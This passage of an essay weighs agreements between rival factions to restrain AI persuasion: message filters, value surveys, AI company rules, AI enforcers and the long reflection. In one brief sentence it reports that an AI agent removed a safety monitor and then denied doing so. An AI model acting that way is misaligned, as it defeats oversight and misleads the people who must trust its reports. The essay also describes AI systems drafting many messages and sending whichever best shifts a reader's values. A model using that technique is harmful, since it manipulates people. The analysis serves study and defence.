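Dai then suggested that the filter could learn what Dai would naturally say and treat anything surprising as a sign that an attacker had already manipulated Dai. Dai explained that this would be dangerous because people do change their minds. If Dai reached an unexpected moral conclusion and wanted to discuss it, Dai's own AI might warn that mentioning it would make Christiano's AI suspicious and could get Dai blocked. People might then keep their most original arguments to themselves, and moral progress would depend on what the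 filters predicted. Mistakes in the filters could also become permanent, because nobody could tell whether a person proposing a correction was sincere or part of an attack.

Christiano replied that he would look at what a message does to the reader instead of guessing whether the sender was compromised. In the simplest attack, an AI drafts several plausible remarks and sends whichever moves the reader furthest toward its goal. The defender can see which way each remark pushes the reader. One push could be chance, but a long run in the same direction would look suspicious.

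Suppose, for illustration, that sincere remarks push Nora toward B's view as often as away from it, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If B's system drafts ten remarks and sends the most effective one, it pushes her about 1.5 points toward B's view on average. One such remark is weak evidence of selection, since about one sincere remark in 16 pushes her as far. But ten selected remarks add up to about 15 points, and the chance that ten sincere ones would do the same is about one in a million. If the system drafted only two remarks each time, it would take about 75 messages for the evidence to be as strong.

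The calculation assumes that sincere conversation wouldn't move Nora toward B on average. If B has the better arguments, it would, and A's filter might then mistake an honest discussion for an attack. Christiano acknowledged a version of this problem. The defender never sees the remarks that the attacker drafted but didn't send, so it may be unable to tell a rigged conversation from one in which the reasons really favor one side. He thought this could happen only when the right answer depends on something that other people know but the reader and their AI don't, or when the reader wants to defer to a process involving other people.

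Dai was less reassured, because both the reader and the AI could miss a philosophical error. Nobody has a reliable account of which kinds of reasoning lead to the truth in philosophy, so an AI may not know what to flag. Christiano's argument is convincing for lies and threats, where there is some standard to check against, but Dai's objection seems right for deep disagreements about values, and their values are what A and B most want to protect.

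Even Christiano wrote that the problem "may be too hard for civilization to cope with", though he didn't think it especially hard in principle. The requirement of similar ability is also a problem for a restraint agreement, because A needs protection most when B's system has become more capable than A's, which is when A's filter is least likely to keep up.

In another discussion, a researcher suggested that an AI could tell its user that a different letter would have persuaded them of the opposite, and ask whether they still wanted to read this one. Dai answered that bad counterarguments can be persuasive too, so an AI could attach this warning to almost any letter, and that the counterarguments might be unsafe to read. Friends might also stop sending each other arguments for fear that the recipient's AI would talk the recipient into the opposite view.

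False alarms would make people even more reluctant to speak. Suppose A's members have 100,000 sincere conversations with B's supporters in a month, and a secret campaign adds 100 more. A filter that catches 90 percent of the campaign's conversations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the sincere ones would raise 1,090 alarms, of which only 90 would be correct. A could use such a filter to give its members a gentle warning, but shouldn't use it to decide whether B forfeits a deposit.

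Reading messages is also the check that most invades ordinary people's privacy. If A's leaders could see Nora's conversations, they would learn of her doubts, perhaps before she had told her friends. Her own assistant could check the messages instead and let her choose which ones to report, but A would then miss the cases in which B had won her over so completely that she no longer wanted to complain.

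### The effects on people

A could ignore the messages and measure whether its members' values were changing. Suppose it surveys members each year about intervening in nature, on a scale from 0 to 100, and their answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is an assumed figure. A wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a real shift and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. To detect a shift of *d* points between two separate groups, such as this year's sample and last year's, the number of people A needs in each group is

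2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / *d*².

Detecting a 5-point shift would take about 390 people per group, and detecting a 2-point shift would take about 2,450. A large faction could run either survey. If it surveyed the same people in both years and their answers had a correlation of 0.8, about 490 people would be enough to detect a 2-point shift.

A real campaign might cause a much smaller average shift. Suppose B's system reaches a tenth of A's members and moves each of them 13 points, about as far as the AI moved people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The average across all members is then 1.3 points, and A needs to survey about 5,800 people per group to detect this shift. If A surveys them several months later, when the effect on each person has faded to 1.9 points, it needs about 270,000 per group. A campaign whose effects fade this much may not matter. But B could also try to cause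 lasting change in a few influential members, which might matter a lot and hardly alter the average.

Asking more questions produces more false alarms. If A asks 20 unrelated questions and tests each at the 5 percent level, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will show a shift even if nothing has happened. A stricter test would prevent this but need a larger sample.

Even if A were certain that its members had shifted a lot, it wouldn't know who caused the shift. They might have watched a documentary about starving deer, heard from a third faction or listened to their own children. To investigate, A could recruit members willing to use a filter that blocked all outside AI messages about nature, and switch it on for a random half of them. If the unfiltered half moved 2 points further toward B, outside AI was probably responsible, though the two halves would talk to each other, which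 would reduce the difference.

The experiment still couldn't show that B had sent the messages, or that anyone had broken a rule. Honest arguments also change people's minds, and the truth clause allows B to make them. A can use a survey to decide when to start an investigation, but evidence of a breach has to come from messages, instructions or a witness.

The surveys would also create dangerous records. To measure whether members' values are changing, A has to find out who is wavering and on which questions, and B would find that list extremely useful. Members might also hide their doubts if they thought their leaders would see their answers. An outside body could collect the answers anonymously and report only averages.

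### Companies as enforcers

If both groups rent their AI from the same few companies, those companies can see the instructions and messages on both sides. The companies' own rules might already prohibit some of what the agreement would ban.

In its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use them for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version also told models not to facilitate the targeted manipulation of political views, a rule OpenAI's customers couldn't override.

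OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company has reorganized the rules around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the company's red lines unchanged. The new text also tells GPT not to get around a prohibition by delegating the work.

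These rules should stop B from using GPT to run thousands of fake accounts. They probably wouldn't stop an open campaign of honest letters, because GPT can take a side when asked, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*. A true message chosen because it works on one listener is harder to classify, and OpenAI would have to decide whether it counted as manipulation.

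A and B could ask for stricter rules than these. OpenAI's 2025 text describes a level of instruction that only the company can set and that neither developers nor users can override, and Mowshowitz found this hierarchy basically the same in the new version. If both factions agreed, OpenAI could set the terms of their agreement at that level for all their accounts. B's staff could not then remove them without OpenAI's help.

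Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for its Claude models, tells Claude not to manipulate the people it talks to. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A model that relies on its character might be better at avoiding kinds of manipulation that no rule mentions. But a treaty needs terms that an outsider can apply, and A would find it harder to prove a lapse of character than a broken rule.

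The models also don't follow these documents perfectly. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 percent on Anthropic's constitution and GPT-4.1 averaged 79 percent on OpenAI's rules, with lower scores on avoiding political manipulation. Both models are old now, but OpenAI admitted in October 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec. Constantin notes that a week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

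Companies could be especially useful against proxies. In earlier agreements between rivals, governments often denied responsibility for groups that campaigned on their behalf. A company could avoid that dispute by limiting how many of A's members any account may approach about wild animals, whoever owns the account. But it would need a list of A's members, and the limit might also block a biologist with no connection to B.

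B could avoid the companies' rules by downloading an open-weight model, which it could run and retrain on its own computers. It could also use a supplier that A had never heard of. Company enforcement would therefore work better against casual breaches by B's supporters, who are likely to use whatever assistant they already have, than against a determined secret campaign by B itself.

The companies may not be neutral either. An AI company has customers to please and political interests, and its employees may favor A or B. If A and B both relied on it to police them, it could quietly apply the rules more strictly to one side. A and B could let an outside auditor compare how the company handled similar requests from each.

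### Unbreakable contracts

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought's William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest that superintelligence could enable "iron-clad contracts" between parties that don't trust each other. They don't discuss persuasion, but A and B could try to apply the idea by jointly building an AI enforcer that controls deposits from both sides and can inspect everything. If the enforcer caught nearly every breach and confiscated a large enough deposit, even a faction that cared little about the future would keep its promise.

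Such an enforcer could solve much of the privacy problem. It could read Nora's conversations and B's files, report only whether B had broken a rule, and delete everything else. It could also run B's system again to see which messages the system had drafted and rejected, information that Christiano's defender lacks.

An enforcer's greater intelligence would help less where A and B disagree about what the rules mean. The enforcer can take B's deposit as soon as B manipulates someone, but it first has to decide what counts as manipulation. If that depends on whether a member's guilt is fitting, even a more intelligent enforcer may not find an answer that both factions accept. The factions could avoid this by giving the enforcer simpler rules, such as a limit on the number of messages, but ordinary inspectors could already check most such rules.

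A and B would also both have to trust the enforcer before they could rely on it instead of on each other. Each would need to check that the other's engineers hadn't given it a hidden loyalty, and checking a superintelligent system for hidden loyalties may be harder than checking for a secret persuasion campaign. Christiano also argues for signing early, when a trustworthy enforcer probably won't exist yet. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* describes a similar difficulty with deals about the world after human-level AI. Such deals have to be made early if they are made at all, but courts typically won't enforce contracts over future income, so some would have to rely on arbitration and enforcement by AI.

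A contract that nobody can break would also preserve its mistakes, so an unbreakable silence clause could stop A and B from correcting each other for centuries. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could make extreme kinds of lock-in technically possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse refer readers to Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* for more about iron-clad contracts. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a summary of that essay, lists AGI-enforced institutions among the things that could have extremely persistent effects.

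The factions could allow changes by mutual consent, but then B would have a reason to manipulate A's leaders into consenting. An expiry date would be safer. If the contract ended after ten years unless both sides signed again, a bad clause would do limited damage, and a faction that suspected manipulation could decline to renew.

### Which clauses are easiest to check

The table lists the four clauses from easiest to hardest to check, assuming no superintelligent enforcer.

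| Clause | What A has to show | Best evidence | What A would probably miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silence | B contacted a member about values | One message | Moral views conveyed through films or jobs |
| Invitation | B's AI approached a member who hadn't asked | A record of who started the conversation | Requests buried in an app's terms |
| Truth | B made a false claim or used a fake identity | A transcript and a fact-check | Misleading selections of true claims |
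| Optimization | B used AI to select or tune messages to change values | Training records, rejected drafts or a whistleblower | Nearly everything, if B keeps its records secret |

The invitation and truth clauses are about equally hard to check. One proven lie is stronger evidence than a dispute over who started a conversation, but checking thousands of claims takes much more work than checking whether a request exists. Fake accounts make every clause harder to enforce, because a group has to connect the account to its rival before it can blame the rival for a violation.

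This order is almost the reverse of one based on respect for persons, so A and B may feel pressure to forbid too much just because a broad ban is easier to police.

The factions could instead look for a rule that is easy to check and achieves part of what the optimization clause was meant to achieve. For example, B might agree to send A's members only texts it had published in an open archive at least a month earlier, with the same wording for everyone. Nora's assistant could quickly compare any letter with the archive, without telling anyone that she had read it. A would have time to prepare a reply, and B couldn't write a special letter for the one person who had once found a dying fawn. B could still test a thousand versions on other people, publish the most effective, and choose which published letters to send Nora. The factions would also need a separate rule for live conversations,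 where nobody can publish the answers in advance.

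## What restraint would mean for a long reflection

A ten-year truce could affect A and B long after it ends if humanity spends those years deciding what to do with the rest of its future. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord hope people will make that decision slowly. In interviews that MichaelA (2020) collected in *Quotes about the long reflection*, MacAskill imagines perhaps 10 billion people spending 10,000 years working out what is valuable before they settle other star systems. He compares those 10,000 years to a few minutes of thought before choosing a career, because humanity might last for billions of years.

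People would first have to reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. They would then keep their options open, committing only to things that look good on nearly any moral view, such as understanding the world better. AI systems could supply arguments, but humans would judge them. MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell an AI to work out what is right and then do it. Ord describes a similar plan in *The Precipice* (2020), and asks for confidence in the broad direction, though not certainty, before each irreversible step.

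A and B disagree about one of those steps. Settlers on other planets could bring predators and parasites or leave them behind. In *For A Deep Reflection*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog warns that people who set out today might spread wild animal suffering across the galaxy, just as people a few centuries ago might have spread slavery.

A long reflection needs people to persuade one another. In a passage quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* lists reason, reflection, empathy and persuasion based on them as the most important ways to improve moral views. The silence clause would therefore forbid some of the persuasion a long reflection needs. But with no limits on AI persuasion, the outcome might depend on who had the most persuasive AI.

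### Hanson's objection

Hanson opposes the long reflection altogether. In *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), he argues that ordinary choices add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse, and that preventing all such changes for centuries would take a world government. People would also get used to a static world of debate and might see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it from ever ending.

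One reply, in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, is that humanity would need to prevent only changes that are irreversible even in principle. Another participant answered that hardly anything except extinction is irreversible if it doesn't matter how hard a change is to reverse. This answer has some force in the case of conversion, because A could in principle win back members it had lost to B but might never manage to if they were happy there.

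A restraint agreement requires far less than a long reflection does. A and B could keep inventing, building and trading, so nobody would need a world government to stop them. But Hanson's point about vetoes still applies. If the truce lasts until both sides agree to end it, whichever side benefits from it can keep it going indefinitely.

Hanson's review of MacAskill's book adds that any central power strong enough to protect reflection might itself stop people's values from changing. That risk is a reason to prefer separate agreements between factions to one worldwide rule on persuasion, since a bad agreement between two factions would leave everyone else free to do better.

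The researcher Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, has a different doubt, which is that plans that assume careful, modest altruists will be in charge help where help is least needed, because a future run by such people is already the least likely to go wrong. Similarly, factions patient enough to keep a restraint agreement may be the ones least inclined to manipulate anyone.

### Separating deliberation from competition

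Christiano's few lines about restraint, written in 2021, are part of a larger argument for "decoupling" deliberation from competition, so that the results of deliberation don't depend on who wins the competition. Deliberation includes working out what we want, learning about the world and resolving disagreements, while competition includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars.

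Competition pushes people to become good at winning, to rely on whichever AI is available first and to adopt whatever ideologies spread best. None of this makes A or B more likely to reach a view about wild animals that its members would really endorse.

A and B could try to pause competition while they think, but they would have to halt any economic development that might give one of them an advantage later. Christiano thinks this would be hard and suggests letting AI systems compete for them instead. A's system would earn money, protect A's members and gather influence. The members would take their time deciding what they wanted, then tell the system how to use that influence. This works only if the systems do what their users intend and are capable enough to keep those users safe. If the most competitive systems have goals of their own, people may lose control over how their society's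 values change.

Persuasion falls partly on both sides of this division. Talking to other people is how we reconcile conflicting wishes, learn what others know and, as Christiano notes, stay sane. The best arguments for a view often come from people who take it seriously. But conversation also lets B leave out awkward facts or play on A's fears. It gives A and B a reason to race, too, because whoever becomes smarter first can manipulate the other. A faction that wanted to go slowly might then hand its thinking over to AI it didn't trust.

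Obedient AI systems don't solve this problem. If B manipulates Nora into changing her aims, her own AI will faithfully pursue the new ones.

One of the two main responses Christiano considers is for A and B to separate, deliberate on their own for a long time and meet again later. They might still trade, but they couldn't really learn from each other. Either might also turn hostile while they were apart, and the other would have trouble finding out. Christiano suggests that they could share details of their histories, or each join a new community whose origins both trusted, but calls such remedies exotic.

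The other response is the restraint agreement, under which the two sides avoid racing ahead or using certain kinds of manipulation. A whole society could adopt such norms, or it could divide into communities with their own norms. Christiano doesn't expect either response to separate deliberation from competition completely.

Any such rule would also most hurt those who can afford a lot of advertising, or whose views come across best in heated argument, and Christiano expects them to use these advantages while they can. Negotiations over a truce could therefore set off the campaigns it was meant to prevent. To avoid this, A and B could agree to suspend their AI campaigns on the first day of talks, before settling anything else.

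### What a truce might keep people from hearing

B may be right about wild animals. If so, and if A's members would agree after hearing B's case, a truce that kept them from hearing it would preserve their mistake, and they might carry that mistake to other planets.

The animals would have no say in the truce. Forethought's MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many groups ended their own mistreatment by persuading, protesting and striking, but that chickens can't. Fawns can't do this either. By promising silence, B would give up the animals' chance to have someone speak for them in return for protecting its own members.

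This is a strong objection to the silence clause and a weaker one to the others. Under the truth and optimization clauses, B could still publish its whole case and argue it in person. But the truth clause could still preserve some errors. *Risks from AI persuasion*, an essay on how persuasive AI could affect society, warns that it will be hard to make AI truthful without locking in our existing biases and assumptions. If the agreement's fact-checkers wrongly believed that fish can't feel pain, B would break the rules by correctly saying that fish can. The checkers should let B make a disputed claim as long as B says who disputes it and why.

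The harm from a delay depends on how long the reflection lasts. Ten years of restraint would hardly matter in a reflection of 10,000 years, unless someone made an irreversible decision in the meantime. But in *For A Deep Reflection*, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that AI might eventually help people make more progress in a few years than they could make alone in 1,000. In that case, ten years of restraint could last longer than the reflection itself.

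### Whether good thinking needs competition

Wei Dai, who debated message filters with Christiano, worries about reflection in a world without competitive pressure. Dai suggests that today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely because societies that adopted them conquered others, avoided being conquered or grew richer. Without such pressure, the standards might decay. People hold some beliefs partly to show which group they belong to, so beliefs can drift as fashions in clothing do.

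Christiano agrees that competition discourages confused thinking to some extent. A community with badly confused ideas about the world normally loses influence to others, but if its share of resources were guaranteed, everyone might have to wait for it to correct them. But Christiano sees little evidence that societies would decay permanently. Dai concedes that evidence about permanent decay is hard to get, but sees severe backsliding already.

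Their guesses about the stakes differ widely. Dai thinks bad deliberation could easily destroy more than half of the future's potential value. Christiano guesses that 10 percent would be lost to "easy" failures, which the wisest people alive today could avoid, and another 10 percent to "hard" ones. Competition might halve the loss from easy failures but wouldn't help much with hard ones. Both are personal guesses, not results from a model or survey.

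On Christiano's numbers, losing all competitive discipline would reduce the future's potential value by about 5 percent. A restraint agreement should cause a smaller loss, because it ends only one kind of competition. The competition in Dai's history also tested beliefs against the world, since an army with bad maps tended to lose. A contest between AI persuaders mostly tests which ideas spread. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that better persuasion technology would make truth matter less to an ideology's success and favor ideologies that spread aggressively. So A and B could limit this contest and still compete in science, farming or medicine, where mistakes tend to show up.

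Ending competition in those areas too would be riskier. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that restricting physical progress could make people less rational and less capable of moral progress. Time alone may also not be enough. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans are bad at philosophy and don't realize how bad, and that fixing such flaws would take a long time and might fail.

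Dai thinks a sane civilization would have many people studying how to define manipulation and enforce agreements against it, and said in 2021 that almost nobody was. Christiano thought the problem of bad deliberation was about as important as AI alignment but received perhaps a tenth to a hundredth of the investment.

### If there are moral truths, and if there are not

If moral realists are right that moral questions have right answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks, each group loses something by not hearing the other's best arguments. MacAskill hoped that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the right answers, and said that if they didn't, he would be more inclined to doubt that such answers exist.

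Silence would weaken that test, since people might disagree only because they had never heard one another's reasons. An open contest between AI persuaders could ruin it, because if everyone ended up agreeing with B, this might show only that B had the best persuader.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are less hopeful about convergence. They note that people with different values already agree on the importance of health and wealth, but mainly because these are useful for almost any purpose. With more advanced technology, people could design lives for a single purpose, and a life designed for maximum pleasure might look nothing like one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible. Even if there are moral truths, many people might avoid learning them, or find them alien and refuse to act on them, so B could give A a sound argument without changing what A does.

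Convergence looks even less likely if there are no such truths. Each person then has to choose which intuitions to keep, how much to care about consistency and how far to let reflection take them. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two people who leave the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after 10 meters but far apart after 100 miles. If B converts A's members, it may have replaced their values without correcting any mistake.

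If there is no moral truth for reflection to converge on, A loses less when B stays silent. But A's members may still hold some of their values because of factual errors or contradictions that they would want to fix, and B has good reason to look for these. Manipulation would also be harder to undo, because no truth would draw people back. An early push from B's system might determine where A's reflection ends.

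A and B don't have to settle this question before they sign. Honest argument is useful either way, and each side has a reason to keep the other in existence. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a very good future might still be possible even if only a small minority found the right moral view, because that minority could trade with everyone else. For some moral views, a small share of resources would be enough. But the minority can't make those trades if someone has already converted it to another view.

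The catchy ideas that MacAskill and Moorhouse warn about might also discourage people from changing their minds again. An honest volunteer could spread such an idea without AI, so the truth and optimization clauses wouldn't reliably stop it. A and B could let a small group of volunteers consider a suspicious argument first, then check a year later whether the volunteers could still state the case against it and whether any had changed their minds back. This would also delay good arguments by a year.

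### Leaving the question to AI

Perhaps A and B wouldn't need to convert each other if wiser minds could settle their dispute. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest post for Forethought, proposes that humanity eventually leave most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reason carefully about ethics and revise their values. These systems would first have to be safely aligned, coherent and good at philosophy, and to have done well with smaller decisions, such as those involved in running a company.

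This goes well beyond MacAskill's earlier plan, in which AI offered arguments and humans decided. Bentham's Bulldog thinks advice alone would achieve too little, because most people probably wouldn't care much if a superintelligent AI told them that wild animal suffering was extremely important.

If there are moral truths, these systems would act on them. If not, they would compromise, like a parliament that gave each moral theory seats in proportion to the number of people who would accept it after ideal reflection. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that such a compromise would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best possible world, and that an unguided future would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the compromise.

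The parliament would give A and B a new reason to fight. If people's reflection starts from the values they hold when the AI takes over, B could gain seats by converting A's members the year before. A truce would have to cover that period, or the AI would have to estimate what people would have concluded if nobody had manipulated them. B could also try to persuade the AI itself, which is supposed to change its mind when it hears a good argument. A truce that protected only A's members wouldn't prevent this. Bentham's Bulldog suggests requiring systems from several companies to agree on a plan, in order to prevent power grabs. This would also make it harder for one faction to win by persuading a single AI.

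An essay in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter (2026) argues that AI may not be able to do all of people's reflecting for them. It distinguishes learning, which AI could greatly speed up, from becoming someone with different values, which happens only through experience, practice and engagement. If an AI told you that, after enough reflection, you would care above all about making a particular kind of crystal, the prediction would give you no reason to start caring about it now. The length of reflection is partly a choice. It might take months if people left nearly all of it to AI, or thousands of years if they insisted on going through it themselves.

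This matters if B says that its system only shows Nora where she would end up anyway. She hasn't become that person yet, and hearing the prediction may help make it come true. Even the fair warning that 950 of the last 1,000 listeners changed their minds could also influence her this way. The essay expects AI to help people change as a mentor, friend or artist does, and says people should judge such influence by its methods and the quality of the relationship, not by its results. That supports rules about how B's system chooses what to tell Nora more than it supports a limit on how many people may change their minds.

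### Three ways to organize the argument

A and B could separate, trading with each other but not discussing values until an agreed date. They could adopt restraint with open argument, keeping the truth and optimization clauses while their members debate and publish freely. Or they could accept an open contest, in which each side uses its best persuaders and everyone has an AI system to help them judge what they hear.

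| Arrangement | Correcting errors | Protection from manipulation | Risk of lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separation | Poor, since each side hears mostly its own arguments | Strong against the rival, but none against a member's own leaders | High if they never meet again |
| Restraint with open argument | Good if members listen to the other side | Moderate, since secret tuning is hard to detect | Fairly low if the agreement can end |
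| Open contest with defensive AI | Good if the systems are evenly matched | Poor for whichever side has the weaker AI | High if one side wins permanently |

Each side's views can drift while the factions are separated. Suppose each faction's average view moves 1 point a year in a random direction on a 100-point scale. The gap between them would typically change by the square root of twice the number of years, which is about 4.5 points in ten years and 10 points in 50. The gap might shrink on one question, but over many questions the factions would probably find more to disagree about. A's leaders could also use AI persuasion on their own members throughout, with no outsiders there to object.

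The open contest may turn into separation anyway. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes how people who fear manipulation by someone else's AI might let themselves and their children see only material that fits their ideology. This could leave isolated groups that can't cooperate or reflect together. Unlike factions that had planned to separate, these groups would have no set date for meeting again.

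Restraint with open argument looks best if A and B can catch at least the more serious breaches. If they can't, a short separation might be safer, because the more honest side will keep to the rules while the other secretly tunes its messages. The open contest makes the most sense between factions whose AI systems are about equally good and likely to stay that way, though neither side can count on that.

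### Norms worth trying

Members could have a right to **reasons on request**, so that anyone in A could privately ask for B's full case. This respects people's choices, but few might use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare people to politicians, who pick advisers that already share their outlook. Nora also can't ask for an argument she has never heard of. Each year, a neutral body could send every member a short list of the other side's new arguments, with one plain sentence on each, and members could ask for the rest.

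**Time before commitment** would let Nora change her mind whenever she liked, but make her wait before doing anything she couldn't undo, such as giving B her savings. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 experiments comparing AI with expert persuaders, most of the AI's effect on policy opinions had disappeared five to ten months later. A wait that long might therefore protect people from much of the effect of a single conversation. The wait would do little if B's system kept talking to her, so the system should leave her alone during that time unless she contacts it.

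Christiano thinks the main danger from easy failures is that people will lock in a bad view, and he is inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible. The same rule could apply to whole factions, so A and B could promise not to build any system that would enforce their present values forever. This seems the most valuable of these norms, because people who can still change course can recover from many other mistakes.

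A **right of reply** would let A attach an answer to anything B published for A's members. This should help members spot errors, but they may believe whichever side they hear first. The factions could test this by showing the two cases to volunteers in random order. If volunteers usually sided with the case they saw first, the factions would need to change the format, perhaps by having each side answer the other point by point.

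People also need **freedom to leave a faction** without losing their property or contact with their families. Otherwise a truce may mainly protect leaders from their own members. This freedom can also replace some of the competitive pressure that Dai fears losing. Christiano would rather see states compete to be good places to live than fight wars, and factions could compete in the same way, which would be much better than competing through persuasion. B might attract members with better jobs instead of better values, but A could respond by improving life for its own members.

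An **expiry date** addresses Hanson's worry about vetoes, provided the agreement ends unless both sides renew it. MacAskill's book describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. A truce that regularly expires keeps the institutional lock-in small. But if AI greatly speeds up reflection, ten years may be too long, and the factions should be able to review the terms whenever their AI systems improve substantially.

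A known end date also weakens the threat of retaliation. In the last month, neither side has much left to lose by cheating. Each can foresee this and may cheat a month earlier, and the same reasoning can apply to every month before that. A and B could reduce the temptation by deciding on renewal in the eighth year, when each still has two years of the other's restraint to lose. They could also leave their deposits in place until a year after the truce ends, so that a campaign in the truce's last week would still cost the cheater money.
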